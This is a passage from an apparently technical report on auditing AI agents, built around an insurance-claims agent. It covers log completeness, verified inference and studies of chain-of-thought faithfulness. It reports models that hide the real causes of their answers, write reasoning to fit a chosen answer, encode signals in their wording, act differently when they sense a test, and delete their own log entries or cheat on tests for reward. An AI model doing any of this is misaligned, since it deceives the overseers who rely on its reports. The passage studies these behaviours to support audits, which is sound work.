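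Two other drafts describe similar schemes. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) uses one published hash to cover the whole run, including calls that the policy blocked, and fixes the policy before the first tool call. The blocked calls are useful evidence, because an agent that tried five times to pay a stranger needs attention even if every attempt failed. *AIDP* (Vandoulas, 2026) proposes a chain from declared intent through authority and execution to the agent's next round of reasoning.

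### Whether the log is complete

All these methods check records that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of an operator's own entries can't show that the operator did nothing wrong. If the operator never records a forbidden action, its entries and the checkpoint are the same as if the action had never happened, so both still verify. A single authentic record can prove a violation, but proving there were none requires independent records that would have shown any violation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

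Records also go missing without any fraud by the operator. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that ordinary monitoring software loses some records, and that agents have deleted their own log entries, both on request and unprompted when deleting them raised their reward.

#### An unlogged instruction from the operator

Suppose a manager adds "be strict with claims from Riverside" to the prompt and removes the line from the log. If the auditor demands an exact rerun or a full proof, the insurer has to reproduce the referral from the logged prompt and the agreed seed. The audit exposes the problem unless the insurer can do this, in which case the hidden line made no difference to that output. An exact check of the model therefore also tests whether the log of its inputs is complete.

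Looser checks, such as testing whether each token is plausible, don't have this property. A notarized transcript contains the line, but the insurer chooses which parts to reveal, so the auditor must require either the whole request or proof that the hidden parts follow the declared template.

If someone phones claims handlers and tells them to deny every claim the agent refers, the call will not appear in any agent log. The auditor could find signs of it only in the outcomes, for example if handlers suddenly denied nearly every referral.

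#### Discarded parallel runs

VET accepts an output if some valid run contains it, so a referral the insurer picked from ten runs would pass. G's protocol publishes its hash after the run completes, when the insurer has already seen the result and can discard it.

The shared seed described earlier prevents the insurer from choosing the random numbers, but tool results can still differ between runs. The insurer must therefore register each run before it starts and publish a final state for every registered run, even one that crashes. If the auditor counts 10,000 starts and 9,940 endings, the insurer must explain the other 60 runs. A restarted run has to reuse the same seed and the tool results already in the log. Otherwise the insurer could stop each run that was heading for approval, blame a crash and try again.

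The insurer can still experiment in private on another machine. Those experiments can't change the registered run, but they could show the insurer which wording of next month's prompt would lead to the most claims being referred.

Some agents have good reason to write several drafts in parallel and keep one. Their declared procedure should include the rule for choosing, and their log has to include every draft. Grigor and colleagues leave proofs for parallel and hierarchical agents to future work.

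#### Context the agent saw but did not record

The agent might have read a note in its memory that this plumber's customers often exaggerate. If the insurer runs its own model, an exact rerun without the note will expose the omission whenever the note changed the output. With a rented model, the provider may add instructions or stored memories on its side of the connection, and a notarized transcript can't show them.

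Summaries cause a similar problem. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarizing older messages to reduce the notary's work. If the log keeps only a summary that mentions a "slow leak", the auditor can't tell whether the invoice used those words. The log should keep the original text and record the summarizing as a step.

Evidence can also fail to reach the agent. Suppose the claimant uploaded a photo of the burst pipe and the harness dropped it. The log would still be a complete record of what the agent saw, and every model call would pass verification. A signed receipt for the upload would let the claimant prove that the photo was missing from the log.

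#### Records outside the operator's control

The best protection against omissions is a log that the harness doesn't write. In the *Hearsay* experiments, a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 false logs that had passed the harness's own check. For the claims agent, such a log could come from the bank that makes the payments or a gateway the auditor controls.

*No Decision Without a Record* examines a stricter rule, under which the component that authorizes tool calls gives no answer until it has safely stored a record of its decision. If storage fails, the agent has to wait. The rule covers only calls made through that component, so an agent with its own password to the payment system could bypass it. The answer also might not reach the agent, so a stored decision may describe an action that never happened. The log therefore needs a separate record of the outcome.

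When several logs are incomplete, the auditor can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all of them using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all actions, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two logs together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both.

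This assumes that each log misses actions independently of the other. If the insurer deliberately kept another 20 actions out of both logs, the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 120. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* lists six conditions that must hold, and nothing in the estimate shows when one of them fails. With only two monitoring logs, the estimated range contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state made it possible to count the missing actions. A bank statement could serve this purpose for the insurer's payments, but an agent that only reads a customer's file leaves no trace in the final state.

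## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasoning produced the decision

Suppose the insurer has done everything described so far. The log of the carpet claim is complete, a proof covers every model call, and the committed reasoning gives the slow leak as the ground for the referral. It is tempting to conclude that the agent referred the claim because of the slow leak. Set out in steps, the argument is:

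1. The committed model wrote this reasoning from the committed inputs.
2. The reasoning gives grounds for the referral.
3. Therefore the model referred the claim on those grounds.

The proof establishes the first premise, and anyone can check the second by reading the text, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one model works out from the invoice that the leak was slow and refers the claim for that reason. Another refers nearly every claim from a certain postcode, then writes whichever policy ground best fits the file. Both produce the same text on the carpet claim. Even a perfect proof system would accept both outputs, because both models ran correctly.

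This can happen without any dishonesty by the insurer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. When they traced its internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. They also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

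The argument needs another premise, that the reasoning produced the decision. This is faithfulness, and it takes different evidence.

### What a commitment to the reasoning does give

Besides stopping later changes, a commitment to the reasoning gives the auditor a fixed text to examine.

The auditor can examine how long the reasoning is. Commercial services often hide a model's reasoning but charge for every token of it. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) cites a single test run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A provider could overstate the count or pad the reasoning with filler, and the customer couldn't tell.

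Under *CoIn*, the provider converts each reasoning token and the block of text around it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It hashes these into the leaves of a Merkle tree and sends the root to a trusted auditor. The customer picks some blocks and tokens at random, and the auditor checks that they belong to the tree. Two small neural networks also test whether the chosen tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the final answer. The system detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged a tenth of the tokens.

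The second network measures only how closely the reasoning and the answer are related in meaning, so reasoning that a model wrote to fit an answer it had already chosen would probably score very well.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) audits the content of the reasoning. It breaks the text into linked segments, from the overall goal down to single operations, and sends each one to an auditor, which can be a program, a language model or a person. No auditor sees the whole text, which makes the provider's model harder to copy. The auditors all commit to their votes before anyone reveals one, so they can't copy each other.

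On 200 examples with annotated steps, *TRUST* was 72.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models. When the team flipped 20% of the votes to imitate corrupt auditors, *TRUST*'s accuracy fell to 63.4% and the majority vote's fell to 61.4%. An audit takes seconds to minutes, depending on whether a person has to review a segment.

Huang and colleagues include faithfulness among the things their system audits, but the auditors have only the text. They can spot a wrong sum or a misquoted policy, but they can't detect the influence of a postcode that the text never mentions.

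### A causal definition

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route from the prompt to the answer. Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the reasoning, along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, there is also a shortcut, P → A. They set three requirements:

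- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures uncertainty in bits.
- **Completeness:** someone who has read the reasoning would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. In symbols, I(P; A | C) is close to zero, where I is the amount of uncertainty that the prompt would remove.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

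Suppose an agent writes "the invoice leaves some doubt" before every decision, but refers 90% of claims from the Riverside area and 10% of the rest. If half of all claims come from Riverside, someone who reads only the text has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing whether the claim comes from Riverside reduces this to 0.47 bits. The stated reasoning is therefore not sufficient, and the difference of 0.53 bits measures how incomplete it is.

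A more fluent agent could pass both tests. Suppose it refers every Riverside claim, approves all the others and always writes a ground that matches its decision. The answer can then be predicted with certainty from the text, so H(A | C) = 0. The postcode adds no further information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) = 0 as well. Jia and colleagues point out that necessity can't be established from transcripts. The auditor has to intervene, for example by replacing the reasoning with an argument for approval and leaving the claim file unchanged. If the agent still refers the claim, the stated reasoning didn't produce the decision.

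These properties are hard to measure in a real model. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to AI judges, one model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other's in 54.3%. The team also tried measures that don't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The models ranked in the expected order when the team measured the uncertainty left by the text, or how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning. They ranked in the reverse order when the team hid the reasoning from the model as it wrote its answer, even though this seems like the most direct test of necessity.

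Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the decision. The account doesn't have to report every calculation. They also want the reasoning to be sound, which is a question of validity rather than faithfulness.

### Planted hints

Researchers don't know in advance how much a postcode affects a particular model's decision, so they introduce an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

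Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates at first, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that they soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

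Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers, and another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
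| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

These rates are much higher than the 2025 ones, even for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both tests and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests the difference arose because the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed. A different automated method put the average for the same 10,276 cases at 82.6%. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but even the best model failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten.

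Models least often acknowledged the hint that most resembles what an agent would see in ordinary office work. For example, a claims agent with memory could easily come across a note that it had referred the same customer's previous claim.

The insurer also has to decide which text to commit to, because many models write a long reasoning text and then a short explanation for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

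| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| Only in the explanation | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 explanations. A keyword search is crude because it can miss paraphrases and count words like "source" or "evaluation" that appear for other reasons. Still, the gap is large enough that an insurer should commit to the full reasoning, since committing only to the explanation that the claims handler reads would leave out much of the evidence.

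### Influence that the text carries without naming

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still have helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the model. They separate two effects by mixing prompts and reasoning texts from different runs. Here is how this might look for the carpet claim, with invented figures for the chance of a referral:

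| | Reasoning written for a Hillside address | Reasoning written for a Riverside address |
|---|---|---|
| **Hillside address in the file** | 30% | 80% |
| **Riverside address in the file** | 40% | 90% |

Changing only the address in the file raises the chance of a referral from 30% to 40%, so the direct effect is 10 points. Changing only the reasoning raises it from 30% to 80%, so the indirect effect is 50 points. Most of the postcode's influence passes through the reasoning, even if neither version of the reasoning mentions a postcode. The Riverside version might instead focus on the word "gradual" in the invoice.

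Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in real models. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning texts were unfaithful by the usual hint test. But when the hint was a professor's opinion, reasoning that didn't mention the professor still shifted the answer towards the hint, in all three models and on all three sets of questions.

They also sampled many answers to each question. Across 16 answers, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, sampling more answers made little difference. Their AI judge found only 31% of the mentions of a hint. They repeated some of the other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

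This is good evidence that reasoning can matter even when it omits an influence, but it doesn't help the claimant much, because the insurer commits to one text per claim, not to the most candid of 16. Reasoning that carries the postcode's influence in disguised form could meet all three of Jia and colleagues' requirements, which concern whether the influence passes through the text, not whether a reader could recognise it. It would fail Barez and colleagues' definition because it doesn't identify an important cause, and that definition is the better one for an audit.

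### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can test whether the stated reasoning was necessary to the answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They introduced an error into one step, such as changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, it had probably followed the false step.

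The results for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, depended heavily on the difficulty of the questions:

| Questions | Accuracy without errors | Followed the error | Followed the error, by human judgment in a smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% | 15% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% | 24% |

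The human figures are lower partly because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers to the hard problems as wrong, but the order is the same.

The researchers had used false numbers only in the school mathematics, so the type of error might have explained the difference. To test this, they planted false statements in the school mathematics too, and the model followed only 6.5% of them. When they planted false numbers in hard arithmetic problems, the model followed 64.5%. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

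A Llama model with 8 billion weights showed a similar pattern, with rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. A small DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason followed far fewer errors, with rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, possibly because it was better at detecting them.

A model that reaches the right answer after an error is planted in its reasoning may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used an AI judge to separate these cases, but the share of correct answers it attributed to ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. The experiment also tests only whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Reasoning that has no effect could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

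For the claims agent, this suggests that the reasoning matters least in easy cases. If the policy lapsed last year, the agent can probably reach the right decision without writing out any reasoning. Deciding whether a leak was slow or sudden is harder, so an error in the reasoning is more likely to change the decision.

### The case for trusting the reasoning

If models depend on their written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) to solve hard problems, they should find it difficult to keep what they are doing out of it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports this view. It argues that the hints in earlier tests were too easy. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down.

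METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve or realistically guess. It supplied 131 clues to the answers, some of which took several steps to decode. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which that reasoning might have omitted both the decoding steps and any mention of the clue.

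This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", the model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wonder what 16 plus 7 is. METR counts this as faithful because it includes every step of the calculation, even though the model made up the dream. It would fail a stricter test that requires the model to admit using the clue.

Even when the reasoning was unfaithful, it could reveal that a model had used a clue. An AI detector that saw the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. METR had to use a somewhat unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. That may have made the models more open about using the clues, though the results held up under some attempts to make them hide their reasoning.

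According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, models rely more on their reasoning when a problem takes more computation and when they have been specially trained to reason. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so part of a long reasoning text may not have contributed to the answer.

METR's findings are reassuring about complicated misconduct. An agent that planned to split a payment into several parts to stay under the cap would probably have to work out the amounts in writing. But a postcode can bias the agent's decision as easily as a hint like "the answer is A", with nothing to work out. METR's detector also had an easier task than the claims auditor, because reasoning that solves a hard problem looks very different from reasoning that decodes a clue, whereas an honest finding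 that a leak was slow may look exactly like a biased one.

### Deciding from the committed reasoning alone

Instead of testing for a shortcut, the insurer can remove it by splitting the agent in two. A writer reads the claim file and produces the reasoning, and the insurer commits to it. A separate decider then receives only that text and approves or refers the claim:

```
C = f(w1, claim file, s1)      the writer produces the reasoning
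A = g(w2, C, s2)               the decider produces the decision
```

The claim file doesn't appear in the second line, so it can affect the decision only through the reasoning. A proof of inference is more useful here than for a single model, because it shows that the decider had no other input. It doesn't show that the decider used the reasoning well, since a decider that referred every claim would also pass. The auditor can easily check for this by giving the committed decider altered versions of the reasoning.

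The split can make the agent less accurate, because the decider can't go back to the file for details the writer left out. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) measures this loss in a model trained to answer questions from its own reasoning, without seeing the question again. Training raised its score on school mathematics from 19.6% to 57.1% and on science questions from 36.1% to 79.9%. Across the tests, it came within about 3 to 4 points of a version that could also see the question. Errors in the reasoning hurt it more than that version, which suggests it relied on the text.

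A less drastic option is to keep one model and change how it learns. In one of Jia and colleagues' methods, only the reasoning part of each text directly updates the model's weights. On mathematics problems, this didn't reduce accuracy. The model still followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but about 90% of the time its reasoning at least implicitly reflected the hint. With ordinary training, such disclosure became rarer as training went on. In a test on repairing code, models learned to cheat by copying in the expected results. Most of the new methods didn't prevent this, but they made it visible in the reasoning, where an auditor could more easily find it.

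Asking a model for faithful reasoning does very little. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on judging whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. Telling the model to explain why each step was necessary raised the measured necessity of its steps only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt raised it from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

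### Reasoning as a program

The decider doesn't have to be a language model. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. For the carpet claim, the writer might produce this:

```
policy_active = True
cost          = 420
covered       = {"sudden"}
leak          = "slow"

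approve = policy_active and cost < 500 and leak in covered
```

The result is False, so the system refers the claim. The auditor can rerun the program in a fraction of a second and see which line determined the result. If "slow" becomes "sudden", the system approves the claim. The program's last line can be part of the declared rule, so the writer only fills in the facts.

As Young notes, this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program. The carpet claim translates easily only because the writer has already made the hard judgment, whether the leak was slow, and recorded it as a single word. The program proves that this word determined the outcome of the claim, but not why the writer chose it.

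### Reasoning written towards a chosen end

The writer has read the whole file, including the postcode. It could decide on a referral first and then write "slow" because that word will produce one. The model in the trigonometry example did much the same when it chose 0.8 to reach 4. The decider would still follow the text faithfully, and both proofs would verify.

Models readily write reasoning that did not produce their answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected examples of this for its tests. For one set, the paper gave a model the correct answer and told it to write convincing steps that led there. For another, it added a user's tentative suggestion to questions that the model had got wrong, and kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the user. The reasoning admitted deferring to the suggestion in only three cases,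 which the paper discarded.

The writer could also hide a signal in its choice of words, for example by using "gradual" for Riverside claims and "slow" for the rest. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode information in their reasoning in ways people can't read. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* reports that its training discourages such codes, partly by penalising text that departs from the model's ordinary writing, but the training doesn't rule them out. Using a fixed program as the decider would remove the problem, because the program uses only the listed facts.

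However, no limit on the text can stop the writer from choosing the outcome, because the decision to approve or refer is a single bit, and any form with room for one honest yes-or-no finding also has room for that bit.

The insurer can limit what the writer sees. It could use a separate model call to classify the leak and give that call only the plumber's description of the damage, without names or addresses. A proof or an exact rerun would then show that the postcode wasn't in the input, so it couldn't have influenced the classification directly. This is the only point at which verified execution supports a claim about reasons, and it shows only that the system did not use a particular fact.

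The insurer has to know in advance which facts to withhold, and other details can still reveal them. For example, the agent might infer that a job is in Riverside from the way a plumber who works only there describes it. The insurer also can't withhold facts that the decision needs, such as the description of the damage. If clumsy spelling in that description made the agent trust the plumber less, the agent could still give "slow leak" as its reason and pass every check described here.

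## Testing stated reasons as predictions of behaviour

A stated reason implies how the agent would have decided if the facts had been different. If the agent referred a claim because the policy had lapsed, it should approve the same claim under an active policy, and it should still refer the original claim if only the claimant's name changes. An auditor can create these altered cases and run the committed model on them. This test changes the facts of the claim, whereas the experiments in the last section changed the reasoning text to see whether the answer changed. It therefore works on a one-line reason as well as on a long chain of thought.

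### Counterfactual simulatability

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict how the model would answer altered versions of a question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines this property for language models in terms of an observer who reads the question, the answer and the explanation. For each altered question, the observer either infers the model's answer or concludes that the explanation implies nothing about it. A good explanation is precise, meaning these inferences match the model's real answers, and general, meaning it supports inferences about many other cases.

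Accuracy alone can make an explanation look better than it is. Most small changes to a claim don't change the decision, so an observer who always guesses "same as before" will often be right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the observer predict each answer both without the explanation and with it:

```
gain            = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without
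normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)
```

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 altered cases correctly without the explanation and 80 with it. The gain is 10 percentage points. The explanation reduced the observer's errors from 30 to 20, so the normalized gain is 10/30, or 33%. A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer.

### Testing "the policy had lapsed"

A claimant asks the insurer for $380 to replace a broken window. The agent refers the claim, gives the reason "the policy had lapsed", and a claims handler denies it. The insurer commits to the log and the reason, and only then does the auditor draw the alterations. Some change a fact that the reason mentions, and others change facts that it leaves out. The auditor runs each version 30 times. Here are invented results for two agents that gave the same reason:

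| Altered fact | What the reason implies | Agent A: referrals in 30 runs | Agent B: referrals in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refer | 29 | 30 |
| Different name | Refer | 30 | 29 |
| Cost of $190 | Refer | 28 | 30 |
| Active policy | Approve | 2 | 26 |
| Active policy, different postcode | Approve | 3 | 4 |

Agent A behaves as its reason implies. Agent B passes the tests on the name and the cost, but these are easy because its reason implies no change in the decision. When the policy is active, agent B still refers the claim unless the postcode changes too. A claimant who knew only about the lapse might renew the policy and expect the next claim to succeed.

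The lapse could still be a real reason for agent B's referral, if either the lapse or the postcode is enough for one. Likewise, if the policy had lapsed and also excluded windows, an honest agent would still refer the claim after the auditor made the policy active. The insurer should therefore have the agent list every ground that would have been enough by itself, and commit to the whole list.

To build an altered case, the auditor takes the inputs from the committed log, changes one fact everywhere it appears, and reruns the agent. If the auditor changes the status to "active" but leaves in a letter confirming the cancellation, the agent may refer the claim because the file contradicts itself. The agent also has to start without any memory of the original claim, because a second claim for the same window under a new name would look like fraud.

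### Random answers and recognisable tests

One run of each version isn't enough. Suppose the agent refers the carpet claim in 30% of runs and the postcode has no effect. If the auditor changes the postcode and runs the agent once, there is a 70% chance that it approves the claim, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the postcode decided the original referral. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a similar objection to existing tests of explanations. These tests tend to rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but a single model can give different answers to the same input.

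The remedy is to compare how often the behaviour occurs under each version of the prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 responses to each version. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, count it as having no effect if the rate moves by at most 15, and exclude edits in between. With samples of this size, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of at most 13 points, so chance would very rarely produce a shift of 50.

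These thresholds detect decisive causes well but tend to miss biases. If a Riverside address raised the chance of a referral from 30% to 40%, the test would probably record no effect. An auditor would need well over 200 runs of each version to detect a bias of that size, since even 200 runs leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points in the difference between versions.

Testing the window claim takes 150 runs. If each run consists of five short model calls, proving all 150 with Sable would cost about $48 and take 19 hours on one GPU. The auditor could save most of that money and time by having the insurer commit to all 150 outputs and then choosing a few to check. Either way, the test is affordable for a few dozen disputed claims but not for all 10,000.

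Even if proofs show that the committed model took the tests, the model could behave differently when it detects a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had detected they were being evaluated. Altered claims should therefore look like ordinary claims and be mixed in with them. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. An earlier method they tried, which edited cases artificially, produced patients whose medical details contradicted each other.

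### How much explanations help

Mayne and colleagues report the most favourable results so far. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. A typical question gave a patient's profile and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Five AI models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations from each of the 18 models improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

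However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Only this second choice showed that the model didn't follow its stated principle.

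The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These replacements produced normalized gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. A predictive reason is therefore only slight evidence that the model has insight into itself. This doesn't weaken the audit, because the audit compares the reason with what the committed model does.

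People may benefit much less than AI observers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct answers out of 700 that could be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had nothing to do with the model's answer. A claims handler who finds the agent's reason convincing could easily make the same mistake.

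In that study, weak AI observers gained about 30 points and strong ones about 15, because the strong ones needed less help. An auditor who measures the gain with a weak observer will therefore overstate how informative a reason is.

The kind of explanation also matters. In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, then asked an AI observer to predict their answers to other questions about it. The models' step-by-step reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while short explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5. But one model's reasoning, which raised accuracy by 24 points for that model, also raised it by an average of 18 points for the other two, so much of what the observer learned was evidently about the passage. Hong and Roth's earlier study found no clear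 difference between the two kinds of explanation, so the advantage of full reasoning may depend on the task.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts. An AI investigator picks a behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times. A separate AI judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation. A full investigation costs one to two dollars.

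In one case, Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, was asked to explain a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, 1 response in 30 was wrong.

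The other edits tested rival explanations. Gemma still made the error 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the program, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters actually do reduced the error rate only to 73%. With the parameters named `upper` and `lower`, the rate was 57%, which suggests that any names implying a range mislead the model. An auditor could investigate a disputed claim the same way, testing the agent's stated reason first and then other possible reasons.

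CHIVE also found stated reasons that failed to predict behaviour. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A claims agent might similarly give most weight to the first document it reads, but explain its decision by citing that document's contents.

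Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help to predict the effect of an edit. They gave an AI observer the conversation and, in some tests, one of three tools that translate a model's internal activations into readable descriptions. The observer scored 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited fact and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

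For now, an auditor who wants to know whether the postcode mattered should change it and rerun the claim. This doesn't work for every question. For example, there may be no clean edit that would reveal whether the agent suspected a test, and better interpretability tools would be valuable there.

### Training models to explain themselves

If a model's explanations predict its behaviour poorly, developers can train it to write more predictive ones. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's answer to an altered question. In one example, a user says that eating a spouse's last doughnut was no big deal, and before training the model agrees without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it first argues that the act was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align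 with your perspective".

This works well for planted hints. On one dataset, the share of influential hints that the observer could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across Hase and Potts's main tests, a score that combines detection and false alarms typically improved by about 35 points. But when they altered ordinary questions, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning text.

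The two scores use different scales, so 35 and 2 aren't directly comparable, but other results support the same conclusion. Models trained on hints did not improve on ordinary questions, and models trained on ordinary questions did not improve on hints. For hints that argue against an answer, training raised the combined score only from 53% to 57%. A developer could therefore report excellent results on planted hints for an agent whose stated reasons on ordinary questions are no more reliable than before.

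Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's more varied cases, with mixed results. Models that learned to answer yes or no to "would this edit change your behaviour?" improved on new cases, conversations from a different source, and planted hints. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well, so the skill didn't seem to come from self-knowledge.

Models that learned to write full explanations did worse. Their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often false. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues got better results because they studied classifications of structured data, while CHIVE searches for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Routine insurance claims are closer to structured data, but disputed claims, which involve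 invoices and letters, are probably closer to CHIVE's cases.

### Different causes, same answers

An agent can pass every test for the wrong reason. Suppose one agent checks whether the policy is active and another checks only whether the customer has paid the last premium:

| Policy | Last premium | Agent that checks the policy | Agent that checks the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
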